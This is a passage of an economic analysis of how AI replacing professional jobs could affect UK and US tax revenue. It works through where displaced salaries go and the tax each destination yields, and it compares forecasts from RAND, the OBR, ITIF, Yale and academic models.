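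Layoff counts get the most attention but are probably the weakest evidence. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, including only about 1,200 in October. The average over the whole period was about 5,000 a month. Goldman also counts 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, but few laid-off professionals, such as graphic designers, will have taken those jobs.

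The count of job cuts attributed to AI could be too high, because companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In a survey of 1,000 US business leaders cited by Chopard and colleagues, 59 per cent admitted using AI to explain hiring freezes. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out graduate jobs that firms quietly stopped advertising.

Tax data cannot yet show whether exposure to AI is reducing earnings. The OBR estimates that the average person's income tax bill peaks at around age 45, so the state loses little revenue today when a 23-year-old misses out on a job. It could lose far more in the 2040s if that person never reaches a senior post. The UK's frozen tax thresholds also raise receipts regardless of AI's effects.

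### Whether displaced professionals will find comparable work

Past technological change supports the optimistic view of AI's effect on earnings. Chopard and colleagues argue that in earlier technological revolutions new jobs made up for the lost ones, although the nature of work changed a great deal. The OBR points out that the UK labour share has stayed at about 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s, a period that includes the spread of computers and the internet. New technology raised incomes, people spent more, and employers created new tasks.

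Some evidence suggests that this can still happen. The large Danish firms that adopted AI moved towards less exposed occupations while keeping their total headcount on trend. In the American payroll data, employment has grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice rather than from textbooks.

Arquié and colleagues reply that AI "has no fixed ceiling", so it may also be able to do the new tasks it creates. Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work in factories and offices, and growing numbers of people moved into jobs that needed more education. Those jobs are the most exposed to AI in the Coface study. Of its 136 least exposed occupations, 84 are in production, construction and repair. A solicitor who retrains as an electrician will probably earn less for years and pay less tax. Public revenue could therefore depend more on what people's new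 jobs pay than on whether they find one.

Goldman's research on people who have lost jobs, reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), found that workers aged 35 and over suffer most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the payroll data, in which experienced workers rarely lose their jobs, because the few who do may still struggle. These workers are also at the age when people pay the most income tax.

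The timing of layoffs may make it harder for displaced professionals to find new jobs. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and that most of the layoffs will probably come during a recession, because companies have tended to save such cuts for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Displaced professionals would then be looking for work when few firms were hiring, and the state would lose their tax payments when its other revenues were already falling.

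## Where the money goes when AI replaces a professional

A firm that stops paying a salary can keep the money as profit, pay it to the company that supplies the AI, charge its customers less, or pay other workers more. Most firms will probably do some of each. The third premise of the fragility argument is that the state collects less tax on these uses than it collected on the salary. This is clearly true of some uses, but on others the state collects as much as before, or more.

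### The tax on each destination

Profit can be taxed twice. The company pays corporation tax, and shareholders then pay income tax on any dividends, at up to 39.35 per cent in the UK in 2026-27. If the company keeps the money, its shares should rise in value, and shareholders pay capital gains tax of up to 24 per cent when they sell. But many shareholders never pay the second tax. Pension funds and people who hold shares in tax-free savings accounts owe nothing on dividends, and most foreign shareholders owe the UK nothing.

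The pattern is similar in the United States. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists the top federal rates as 37 per cent on pay, 21 per cent on company profit and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains. Most dividends are also taxed at 23.8 per cent, so profit paid straight out to a rich, taxable investor is taxed at about 40 per cent in all, slightly more than the top income tax rate on pay. In practice, profit is taxed less than pay because companies keep much of it and because, as Axios points out, retirement accounts and charitable endowments own many of the shares.

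A payment to an AI supplier reduces the buyer's taxable profit, just as the salary did, so the tax collected on that money depends on the supplier. A UK supplier pays corporation tax on its profit, and its staff pay tax on their wages. But a fast-growing supplier may have little taxable profit for years. Companies that reinvest can deduct the cost of their investments from their profits, as the accounting professor Bret Bogenschneider argues in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. UK companies can usually deduct the whole cost of new servers in the year they buy them. A foreign supplier normally owes UK corporation tax only on profit it makes through a UK base.

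If the firm cuts its prices, the money goes to its customers. A business customer then has lower costs and pays corporation tax on the extra profit. A household pays no tax on the saving, but it will probably spend the money on something else, and the state can tax the wages and profits of the businesses it buys from.

The money could also go to the remaining colleagues, especially if AI makes them more valuable to the firm. Spencer Bastani, an economist quoted by Transformer, says that workers who earn higher salaries because of their tools will also pay more tax.

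### One £150,000 post at UK rates

An employee on £150,000 costs the firm £171,750, including £21,750 of employer national insurance. The state collects £80,464 of that, or 47 per cent, in income tax and national insurance. For a typical worker, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax at about a third of labour cost.

Suppose AI takes over the whole job at almost no cost and the firm keeps the full £171,750 as UK profit. Corporation tax at 25 per cent is £42,938, so the state collects £37,500 less than before. If the company pays the remaining £128,812 as dividends to people in the top tax band, they owe about £50,700 more, and the state collects more than it did on the salary. That almost never happens with a large listed company, because UK individuals directly own only about a tenth of the shares in UK-listed companies by value and overseas investors own more than half.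 If a tenth of the dividends went to people in the top band and the rest to shareholders who pay no UK tax on them, dividend tax would add only about £5,000.

Law firms and large accountancy practices are mostly partnerships, which do not normally pay corporation tax. The partners pay income tax and national insurance on their shares of the profit, and those already in the top band pay 47 per cent on any extra profit. Suppose a partnership replaces a £150,000 lawyer with AI, and top-band partners keep the £171,750 it saves in salary and employer national insurance. They pay about £80,700 on that money, so the state loses almost nothing.

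The next table compares these cases with pay rises and with payments abroad. Each row assumes that the whole £171,750 goes to one destination.

| Where the £171,750 goes | Tax the UK collects |
|---|---|
| The original employee, on £150,000 | £80,500 |
| Company profit, before any tax on shareholders | £42,900 |
| Company profit, all paid as dividends to UK individuals in the top tax band | £93,600 |
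| Partners in the top tax band | £80,700 |
| Pay rises for colleagues already in the top tax band | £92,600 |
| Pay rises of nearly £5,000 each for 30 colleagues on £30,000 | £64,200 |
| A supplier taxed abroad | £0 |

Money that goes to pay rises for top earners yields more tax than the original salary did, because these workers already earn enough to be taxed at the top rates on every extra pound. In the table, the state loses the most tax when companies keep the money or send it abroad.

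If the displaced employee finds another job at £50,000, the new salary yields £7,486 in income tax, £2,994 in employee national insurance and £6,750 in employer national insurance, about £17,200 in all. In the profit case, this brings the state's total to £60,200, a quarter less than before. If the money goes to a supplier abroad, the state collects only the £17,200, nearly four-fifths less than before. Both totals assume that nobody else would have filled the new job. If someone would have, the state gains little from it.

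### Payments to suppliers abroad

An employer will rarely pay an AI supplier as much as it paid the worker, because then it would have little reason to switch. Suppose it pays an American company £20,000 a year for an AI agent and keeps the other £151,750 as profit. It then owes £37,900 in corporation tax on that profit, only £5,000 less than if the AI were free. Every extra £1,000 the supplier charges reduces UK corporation tax by £250.

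Banks and insurers are a partial exception because they cannot reclaim most of the VAT on the services they buy. A bank that replaces staff with foreign AI therefore pays some UK VAT on the purchase, which it did not pay on salaries.

A supplier can charge more if customers have few alternatives. The share of the money that leaves the country could also grow as AI becomes more capable. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* suggests that AI businesses capture a rising share of total output when AI does whole jobs rather than assisting staff, and that this is arguably already visible in software. A UK firm that moves from a few AI subscriptions to a complete accounting service might then pay most of its accounting budget to a company abroad.

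The United States has less to lose in this way, because many of the largest AI suppliers are American, but it does not automatically collect tax on all their profits. A company that moves the rights to its AI model to a foreign subsidiary can report some of its profit there, even if its customers and engineers are in the United States. Price and Suresh recommend ending tax avoidance schemes like this.

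### RAND's two questions

In their August 2026 RAND study, Price and Suresh assess the risk to US federal revenue by asking whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI suppliers charge monopoly prices or sell close to cost. A supplier with a monopoly can charge almost as much as the worker cost. If it has many rivals, it has to lower its price towards the cost of inference, the computing power and electricity needed to run the model.

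The two answers to each question give four scenarios.

| | AI at monopoly prices | AI sold close to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find new jobs | Taxes on pay recover after a shock, and companies pay tax on larger profits | Taxes on pay recover after a shock, but prices and profits fall |
| Displaced workers do not find new jobs | Most of the lost pay becomes profit, which bears less tax | The state loses taxes on pay and gains little from profit |

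Price and Suresh apply this framework to a hypothetical extreme in which AI displaces all human labour and to a transitional case in which it displaces 10 per cent of the workforce. They conclude that federal revenue is highly vulnerable, that losing high-income jobs would do disproportionate damage, and that taxes on larger corporate profits would not fully replace the lost taxes on pay unless Congress raised corporate tax rates significantly. The loss would also spread to other businesses, which would earn less as households that lost their wages spent less.

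Under monopoly pricing, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour, by one estimate. Doubling the 21 per cent US federal rate gives 42 per cent, close to the combined rate of about 41 per cent for income tax and the Medicare payroll tax on a top earner's last dollar of salary. The comparison fits lawyers and bankers better than the average worker, whose pay is taxed at an effective federal rate of about 27 per cent. In the UK example, the corporation tax rate would have to rise from 25 to 47 per cent for the profit to yield as much tax as the salary.

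The table gives rough estimates from a simple calculation, separate from RAND's simulations. US wages total roughly $13 trillion, and total federal revenue is close to $5.2 trillion. The calculation assumes that displaced workers find no new jobs, that under monopoly pricing all lost wages become US profit taxed at 21 per cent, and that nothing else in the economy changes.

| Who loses their job | Tax lost on pay (the whole loss if AI sells at cost) | Tax gained on profit under monopoly pricing | Net loss under monopoly pricing |
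|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of workers, on average pay | $351 billion | $273 billion | $78 billion |
| 10% of workers, on twice the average | $832 billion | $546 billion | $286 billion |
| All workers | $3,510 billion | $2,730 billion | $780 billion |

The second row uses an effective rate of 32 per cent, roughly what a single person earning $160,000 pays, including the employer's contribution. The displaced workers' wages are twice those in the first row, but the net loss under monopoly pricing is almost four times as large, because the gap between the tax rates on their pay and on profit is much wider. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether AI replaces software developers or call-centre staff. Transformer suggests that unemployment of 20 per cent, the top of a range mentioned by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, could cut revenue from employment by around a fifth. But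 Amodei was talking about entry-level office jobs, which pay less than average, so the loss would probably be smaller.

The last row is a limiting case rather than a forecast. If nobody earned wages, few people could buy what the AI produced, and the profits in the table would not exist unless the government or the owners gave people money to spend. Price and Suresh suggest planning a universal income or similar payments for scenarios in which displaced workers find no new jobs.

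The results also depend heavily on whether workers find new jobs. If a tenth of all workers, with average earnings, lost their jobs at once and took six months to find similar ones, the federal government would lose about $175 billion, or 3 per cent of a year's revenue. RAND concludes that the shock would be equivalent to a recession even if workers were successfully re-employed, which is plausible if the wider loss of spending is included. The revenue loss would still be much smaller than in 2009, when federal receipts fell by about a sixth.

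### How fast the jobs would have to go

RAND's brief of 18 November 2026, by Wenger with Price and Monique Martineau, applies the same two questions and four scenarios to a more gradual change. It estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals most affected. The researchers used RAND's budget model to estimate what the government would collect in taxes on personal incomes, payrolls and companies in each scenario. They conclude that replacing people in the top 10 per cent of earners poses "a real risk to the federal budget". They recommend raising the demand for human labour and finding revenue that does not depend on wages.

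RAND's estimate that 10 per cent of jobs would be displaced is within the range of other forecasts. Transformer reports that Goldman Sachs's baseline was 6 to 7 per cent, with a range of 3 to 14 per cent under different assumptions. Goldman's later estimate was one worker in 11, or about 9 per cent.

The speed of automation matters at least as much as the total. Spread evenly over 15 years, RAND's range is 0.7 to 1 per cent of working hours a year. If each displaced worker took six months to find a similar job, at most about half a per cent of working hours would be lost at any time. The federal government would lose less than $20 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its revenue, far less than in a recession. A gradual change would do serious damage only if many people stayed out of work or accepted much lower pay, or if employers made most of the cuts in one downturn.

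ITIF expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, and argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell "dramatically and persistently over many years". This is a good answer to the 15-year scenario as long as the new jobs pay well, but a short, expensive shock is still possible.

A more basic objection to RAND is that the number of jobs may be the wrong thing to count. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, in which Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner summarize their own research, argues that job losses might have no automatic effect on the budget beyond the effects of faster productivity growth and a changed distribution of income. If AI produces what the displaced workers used to produce, tax revenue depends on who receives the income and what rate they pay on it.

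The UK table supports both sides. If the lost salary reaches partners and top earners as personal income, revenue holds up, as Dynan and colleagues argue. If it stays inside companies or goes to pension funds and foreign owners, the state loses roughly half the tax, which is close to RAND's result.

### Why cheap AI could cost a treasury more

RAND argues that a government loses more revenue when AI is cheap, even though cheap AI makes the country richer. The reason is that competition lowers prices. When one accountancy firm replaces its staff with AI, its costs fall and its profit rises. If rivals can buy the same AI at the same low price, they undercut the firm, and it has to cut its fees to keep its clients. Eventually the fees barely cover the running cost, leaving little profit to tax. Businesses that have never used AI can also lose their profits if an AI service does the same work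 for much less.

If prices fall across the economy, public finances can suffer further, because tax receipts shrink with the cash value of output but government debts do not. A government that owes 100 per cent of GDP would owe about 105 per cent after a 5 per cent fall in cash GDP, without borrowing more. Under a progressive income tax, lower cash wages would also move people into lower tax bands.

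If competition pushes down the price of automated work, the effect on corporation tax depends first on who the customers are. Suppose a firm sells tax advice to other UK companies for £200,000 a year and replaces its £150,000 adviser with AI that costs £10,000 from a supplier abroad. If the fee stays the same, the firm makes £190,000 in profit and pays £47,500 in corporation tax, assuming that every company here pays the main rate of 25%. If the fee falls to £12,000, the firm makes only £2,000 and pays £500. But its clients now spend £188,000 less on tax advice, which raises their profits by the same amount and their tax by £47,000, so the total is still £47,500. Much professional work is sold to other businesses, so some of the profit lost to lower fees would go to the clients, unless they too had to cut their prices.

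Unlike businesses, households don't pay corporation tax. If they saved £188,000 on conveyancing and legal advice and spent it all on services from UK workers on £30,000 a year, it would pay for between five and six jobs. Income tax and national insurance on those jobs would come to about £48,000, almost the same as the corporation tax in the business case. However, shareholders may also spend their profits after paying 25% corporation tax, so monopoly pricing can still bring in more tax if the owners live in the UK. Cheap AI also raises this revenue only if there are people to hire. If displaced professionals can't or won't do the work that households now want to buy, prices or imports rise instead. This makes RAND's two questions harder to separate than the table of four scenarios suggests.

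The argument is weakest in its claim that prices will fall more widely. Computers have become much cheaper over several decades, yet cash GDP in the United States and the UK grew in almost every year. People spent what they saved on other things, and central banks, which aim for inflation of about 2 per cent, can cut interest rates when overall prices threaten to fall. Central banks could still be unable to prevent a fall if AI made a large part of the economy cheaper within a few years, especially if interest rates were already near zero. Japan's cash GDP was lower in 2012 than in 1997, after years of mildly falling prices, and its public debt grew greatly, although technology was not the main cause. To reduce the danger, Price and Suresh suggest monetary or fiscal tools to stabilise cash demand, used with caution because fiscal support could add to the debt.

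For a country that imports its AI, cheap AI is probably better for revenue. If a foreign monopolist charged £150,000 for an agent to replace the employee who costs £171,750, the UK firm would make £21,750 more profit and pay £5,400 in corporation tax on it. If competition brought the price down to £10,000, the firm or its business customers would make £161,750 more profit, and the UK would collect £40,400. RAND's ranking of the two prices assumes that the monopolist pays tax to the same government that lost the salary taxes. That assumption is more reasonable for the United States than for the UK.

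Even for the monopolist's home country, the profit may arrive late. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with some workers whom AI can replace and others whom it makes more productive. It tests whether a tax on the AI monopolist's profit could pay for transfers that leave no group of workers worse off. In the model, when AI first becomes good enough to compete with people, monopoly profits accumulate too slowly to cover what the displaced workers need, so the government also has to tax the workers who gain from AI. The profit tax raises enough by itself only at high levels of AI productivity.

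If an AI system costs only slightly less to run than a lawyer costs to employ, even a monopolist can't charge much more than the running cost, because clients would hire the lawyer instead. In the early years, much of the lost salary would therefore go on electricity, chips and data centres, leaving little monopoly profit to tax. RAND's assumption that most of the replaced pay becomes profit applies better to a later stage, when running the AI costs far less than employing a person.

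Competition may not last, either. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash in the AI industry, like those that followed railway booms, could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Prices might then rise after employers had already cut the jobs that AI replaced. A UK firm that had laid off its junior accountants would have little choice but to pay more, which would reduce its taxable profit in the UK.

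## Whether growth makes up for a smaller wage share

AI could lower the share of national income that a government collects and still leave it with more money if the economy grows enough. The fourth premise of the fragility argument is that the economy won't grow enough. Economists who have modelled the question disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about how far pay will fall and whether public spending will grow as fast as the economy.

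### The break-even condition

Tax revenue is *t*, the average tax rate on the whole economy, multiplied by GDP. Suppose a shift from pay to profit lowers the rate from *t₀* to *t₁*, while AI makes GDP larger by a fraction *g*. Revenue keeps its level if *t₁* × (1 + *g*) = *t₀*, so the growth needed is

*g* = (*t₀* − *t₁*) / *t₁*

The fall in the tax rate, *t₀* − *t₁*, equals the fall in the labour share multiplied by the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, so a country with a small gap needs little extra growth to maintain its revenue. If the tax rate falls by a small percentage, GDP has to grow by about the same percentage. Larger falls require disproportionately more growth, so if the rate falls by a tenth, GDP has to grow by a ninth, and if it halves, GDP has to double.

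Growth in this formula means output beyond what the economy would have produced without AI. Governments already rely on ordinary growth to pay for rising pensions and public sector wages, so they can't count it again as compensation for lost tax.

### A UK scenario in which the wage share halves

In July 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated how tax revenue would change if wages and salaries fell from 40 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 per cent in 2075-76 and profits rose to match. This shift is at the upper end of those economists have explored, although Korinek and Lockwood consider a larger one. The OBR uses effective tax rates of 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, a gap of 19 points. Moving 20 per cent of GDP from wages to profits therefore lowers revenue by 20 × 0.19, or 3.8 per cent of GDP, leaving taxes at about 34 per cent of GDP instead of 38. The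 loss is about as large as the onshore corporation tax the UK expects to collect in 2030-31.

By the break-even formula, output would need to be about 11 per cent higher to offset the lost revenue (3.8 divided by 34.2). Over 45 years, that is a little under a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth a year. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives from less than 0.1 to 0.8. If the central figure lasted all 45 years, the economy would be about 9 per cent larger than otherwise, and the state would recover most of the loss. Modest extra growth can therefore keep revenue level despite a very large fall in the wage share, provided the fall happens slowly.

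The OBR's scenario keeps GDP the same with and without the shift, so it shows only the effect of the changed mix of income. It also holds both effective tax rates constant, although AI could change who earns what and future governments could change the law. The OBR assumes that existing taxes catch all the extra profit, but warns that some of the gains could go offshore or to parts of the economy that are hard to tax.

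The 46 per cent rate probably overstates the loss. It appears to be all income tax and national insurance, about 18.5 per cent of GDP, divided by wages and salaries alone. But people also pay income tax on pensions, rent and dividends, and dividends would presumably rise if profits did. Counting only PAYE and national insurance, about 16 per cent of GDP, gives a rate near 40 per cent and a loss of about 2.7 points, which 8 per cent more output would offset. The loss would be larger if high professional salaries fell most, because the state collects more than the average rate on them.

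The labour share may not fall at all, since it held steady while computers spread. The economists Drozd and Tavares have suggested that AI could have a different effect, because earlier technologies took over tasks that were already heavily mechanised.

### How much of the growth public spending absorbs

Keeping revenue level is enough only if spending stays level too, but public sector pay tends to rise with other wages. If public spending is *E* and a fraction *k* of it grows with the economy, the budget balance survives the shift from pay to profit only if

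*g* = (*t₀* − *t₁*) / (*t₁* − *kE*)

UK public spending before debt interest is forecast at 40 per cent of GDP in 2030-31. On the OBR's tax figures, and with non-tax receipts held constant, output would have to rise by 11 per cent to make up for the smaller wage share if no spending grows in proportion to GDP, and by about 27 per cent if half of it does. If all of it does, no amount of growth is enough, because each extra £100 of GDP brings in about £34 of tax and adds £40 of spending.

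The OBR found much the same in a separate scenario with faster productivity growth and an unchanged wage share. Raising productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points a year lowers government debt in 2075-76 by about 120 per cent of GDP. This assumes that staff costs, investment and welfare payments rise with GDP while other spending rises only with prices. If total spending before interest instead keeps its share of GDP, as it broadly has for 50 years, the extra growth lowers debt only slightly.

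### How far the US labour share would have to fall

ITIF makes the opposite case in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, using a simple model to estimate how far the US labour share would have to drop before tax revenue fell. The model starts with a labour share of 57 per cent of GDP and revenue of about $4.7 trillion. If the share stays there, a year of average growth raises revenue to about $4.9 trillion. With the same growth, revenue would fall below $4.7 trillion if the share dropped to roughly 52 per cent.

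For revenue to stay below its starting level, the wage share would have to keep falling, to about 47 per cent in the second year and 21 per cent in the tenth. Since it has fallen by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year over the past 73 years, ITIF says the scenario "borders on implausible".

ITIF's arithmetic is correct, but its test is very easy for the tax system to pass because it compares cash totals. A rise from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion in one year is more than 4 per cent, which must include inflation. A government that collected $4.7 trillion in both years would be about 4 per cent short of what it expected. By the tenth year, with the labour share at 21 per cent, revenue would have fallen from 17 per cent of GDP at the start to about 11 per cent, yet by ITIF's test the tax base would have only just begun to erode.

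The model also leaves out federal spending. Over the same ten years, rising prices, rising wages and a growing number of pensioners would all increase federal costs. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official US budget projections, expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030 before any such loss.

ITIF's assumption that lost wages bring in no tax when they turn into profit works against its conclusion. ITIF taxes labour income at only 17 per cent, so if the government collected even 10 per cent of that profit, the labour share would have to fall more than twice as far to reduce revenue by the same amount. Price and Suresh count the tax on the extra profit and still find that it doesn't replace the lost income tax. ITIF has good grounds for saying that a slow shift from wages to profit won't reduce the federal government's cash receipts, but that doesn't show that the government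 could keep paying for the same services.

### Four American scenarios over 30 years

Dynan and colleagues cover both revenue and spending. They start from the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056, and add four scenarios for AI's effects. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, against the CBO projection |
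|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 39% of GDP lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 16% higher | 49% of GDP lower |
| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 16% higher | 49% of GDP lower |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% higher | 49% of GDP lower |

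Most of the improvement in the first scenario comes from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and much of that lag results from programme rules. Social Security, the federal pension, bases a new retiree's benefit on wages but then raises it only with prices, so benefits fall behind wages when wages grow faster than prices. Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, covers fewer people as incomes rise past its limits.

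Another part comes from how forecasters treat defence, transport, research and other spending that Congress decides each year. Dynan and colleagues assume this spending rises with inflation for ten years and, after a transition, with GDP. It falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056.

Revenue rises by only 0.14 per cent of GDP after 30 years, as growing incomes push people into higher tax bands. Another 7 points of the 39-point improvement in debt come from growth shrinking existing debt relative to GDP, after subtracting the effect of higher interest rates. If interest rates didn't rise, debt would be lower by a further 12 per cent of GDP. If all spending before interest kept its share of GDP, only about 9 points of the improvement would remain.

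The third scenario gives the same figure as the second because Dynan and colleagues assume that job losses don't reduce GDP. In this scenario, three million people are out of work at any given time, but others make up for the lost work by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. Dynan and colleagues also leave out the extra benefits that people without jobs would claim. They say that debt would fall by less if the lost work did reduce GDP.

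### How inequality changes revenue

The economy grows at the same rate in both scenarios, but debt falls by ten points more in the second, where the gains go to the richest households, than in the first, where everyone shares them. The US income tax takes a larger fraction of high incomes, and the richest fifth of households pay 25.9 per cent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households. Dynan and colleagues apply the higher rate to all the extra income. By the end of the 30 years, this brings in about 0.7 per cent of GDP more each year than in the first scenario. Medicaid spending offsets a little of this, because poorer households stay poor enough to qualify.

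Revenue would instead fall if AI made pay more equal, as Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab point out in the conclusions that TaxProf Blog quotes. Dynan and colleagues mention research suggesting that AI may help less educated workers most, but they don't model that case. That case is closest to the fragility argument, in which professionals lose ground and lower-paid workers don't.

At UK tax rates, moving income from people in the top tax band to people on £30,000 costs the state about a sixth of the amount moved. The evidence on pay so far doesn't establish whether AI is shifting income towards or away from top earners.

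Rising inequality offers little reassurance to a state that depends on taxing professional salaries. Extra income for the richest fifth helps the budget, but that fifth includes the solicitors, accountants and programmers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. The group's total income could rise while many of its members' incomes fall sharply.

### The tax rate on AI profits

In the fourth scenario productivity growth rises by twice as much as in the others, but debt falls by no more than in the second and third. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect only 15 per cent of it. They reach this figure in four steps:

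1. Some investments earn just enough to cover the cost of financing them. For these, the CBO expects a tax rate of about 6 per cent on equipment and 21 per cent on buildings, and Dynan and colleagues use 10 per cent as a rough average.
2. Income from existing assets, and profit above the normal return on an investment (economic rent), bear more tax. The company pays 21 per cent, and its shareholders pay about 9 per cent in capital gains tax, a low figure because they can put off selling and their heirs escape tax on earlier gains. Together this makes 1 − (0.79 × 0.91), or 28 per cent.
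3. They assume that half of AI's profits are of the first kind and half of the second, which gives 19 per cent.
4. They lower this to 15 per cent to allow for tax evasion.

This rate is 42 per cent below the 25.9 per cent the richest fifth pay on their income as a whole, so the estimate reduces the extra tax by the same proportion. If the extra income had gone to both work and capital in the richest fifth, debt would have been lower by 94 per cent of GDP, and smaller relative to the economy than it is today. The tax rate on profits therefore matters about as much as doubling the boost to productivity.

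The third step is the weakest, because nobody knows what kind of profit AI will produce. If it is mostly economic rent, earned by a few suppliers with little competition, the rate before evasion would be close to 28 per cent and the result would move towards the 94 points. If it is mostly the ordinary return on chips, the rate would be nearer 10 per cent. The 28 per cent could also be too high. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) cites a US tax authority study that puts the effective rate on capital gains at around 5 per cent. Using that figure would lower the 28 per cent to about 25.

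Dynan and colleagues apply the 15 per cent rate only to the extra income from growth. But when workers lose their jobs, the income they were already earning also moves to capital, where it is taxed at a different rate. Dynan and colleagues leave this out, explaining in a footnote that the effect might be small if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid and so pay little income tax. That assumption is reasonable for call-centre staff but not for lawyers, who are generally well paid.

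By a rough calculation, correcting the omission could remove about a sixth of the 49-point improvement. If the 6 per cent of workers who drop out earned twice the average, they would have earned 12 per cent of all pay. All the growth goes to capital in this scenario, so the labour share falls to around 42 per cent of GDP by the end, and their pay would be about 5 per cent of GDP. Taxing that at 15 per cent rather than 25.9 per cent reduces revenue by about half a per cent of GDP a year. If the loss built up evenly over 30 years, it would add roughly 8 per cent of GDP to the debt before interest.

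### Shorter forecasts for the United States

The Yale projections reach only to 2030. In the rapid scenario, the economy grows by 3.3 per cent a year and the labour share falls. Growth adds between 6 and 7 per cent to federal revenue, but the lower average tax rate offsets about half of that, leaving a net revenue gain of 3.3 per cent.

The $216 billion revenue gain is about a tenth of the deficit expected that year, Axios points out, so it falls far short of solving the deficit problem, as some politicians hope AI will. With slow AI growth, revenue hardly changes. Iselin told Axios that without changes to the taxation of capital, the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

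An earlier Yale report, from May 2026, looked at debt instead of revenue. It found that 2.5 per cent annual productivity growth, the median forecast of a group of economists, would slow the rise in debt relative to GDP and eventually reverse it. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) explains that this result depends on holding federal spending steady. Yale also modelled paying each displaced worker either $5,500, about what the government spends on an unemployed person, or $42,400, about what it spends on a retired one. In both cases debt still rose, but ended up lower than without AI. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the results come from putting other people's productivity forecasts into a simple model, and Yale doesn't present them as predictions.

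Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, start from a larger boom, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity that would cut the annual federal deficit from about 6 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent by 2036. Five effects specific to AI could together reverse more than half of that reduction: longer lives, fewer people in work, income moving from labour to capital, higher interest rates and an arms race. Only the shift to capital and part of the fall in employment reduce tax revenue. The rest is extra spending, including about $60 billion a year more in debt interest by 2036, according to Bove.

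The 1990s boom is the best recent example of growth improving a government's budget. Bove cites earlier Brookings research, which found that the surge in share prices and economic activity raised annual federal revenue by 2.2 per cent of GDP, with capital gains tax contributing most. That increase had eroded within a decade. An AI boom might similarly help the budget while share prices are rising, then leave it short when they fall.

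These forecasts have little observed growth from AI to draw on. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects of AI on productivity growth so far. They think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. If firms cut professional jobs before the technology raises output much, revenue would fall first and recover later.

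### When automation replaces most labour

Casas and Torres (2022), in *Government size and automation*, reach the most pessimistic result. In their model, firms can produce goods either with workers and ordinary equipment or with only "autonomous capital", meaning AI and robots. They set taxes on pay, consumption and profits at the average for rich countries, then raise the weight of the autonomous method from zero to 45 per cent and compare the resulting economies in the long run. Paid work almost disappears at 45 per cent, a level they chose to match a 2017 estimate of the share of work tasks that existing technology could automate.

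In the model, tax revenue falls from 42 per cent of output to 11 per cent. Taxes on pay, including social contributions, drop from about 25 per cent of output to 3, and consumption taxes from 15 to 5. Capital income tax revenue rises only slightly, from 2.7 per cent to 3.3. The government taxes capital income only after deducting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. AI and robots wear out at 20 per cent a year, compared with 6 per cent for other equipment, so much of the income they generate goes on replacing them and is not taxed.

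If revenue fell from 42 to 11 per cent of output, output would have to grow to nearly four times its size to keep total revenue level. At the highest levels of automation, output grows enormously and revenue grows too, though much more slowly. But until automation reaches about 30 per cent, output stays flat or falls slightly while the tax share declines steadily, so revenue also falls in absolute terms. To keep revenue at 42 per cent of output by taxing capital alone, the government would need to raise the capital tax rate from 24 per cent to about 77 per cent at full automation.

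Two assumptions make the model too pessimistic for an economy in which AI takes over only some professional work. Casas and Torres assume perfect competition, so no AI company earns a monopoly profit that the government could tax. They also assume that households choose to work fewer hours as machines take over, with no new tasks to draw them back. Their main result held when they varied how easily machines can replace the traditional method, but they did not vary either of these assumptions. The model is better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

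The models are more consistent with each other than their headlines suggest. Revenue usually rises in cash terms when output grows, and usually falls as a share of GDP when income shifts from wages to capital. Whether the budget improves depends mostly on spending. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* models European countries and includes the cost of public services, which most of the other models leave out.

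| Model | Extra output from AI | Labour share | Public spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
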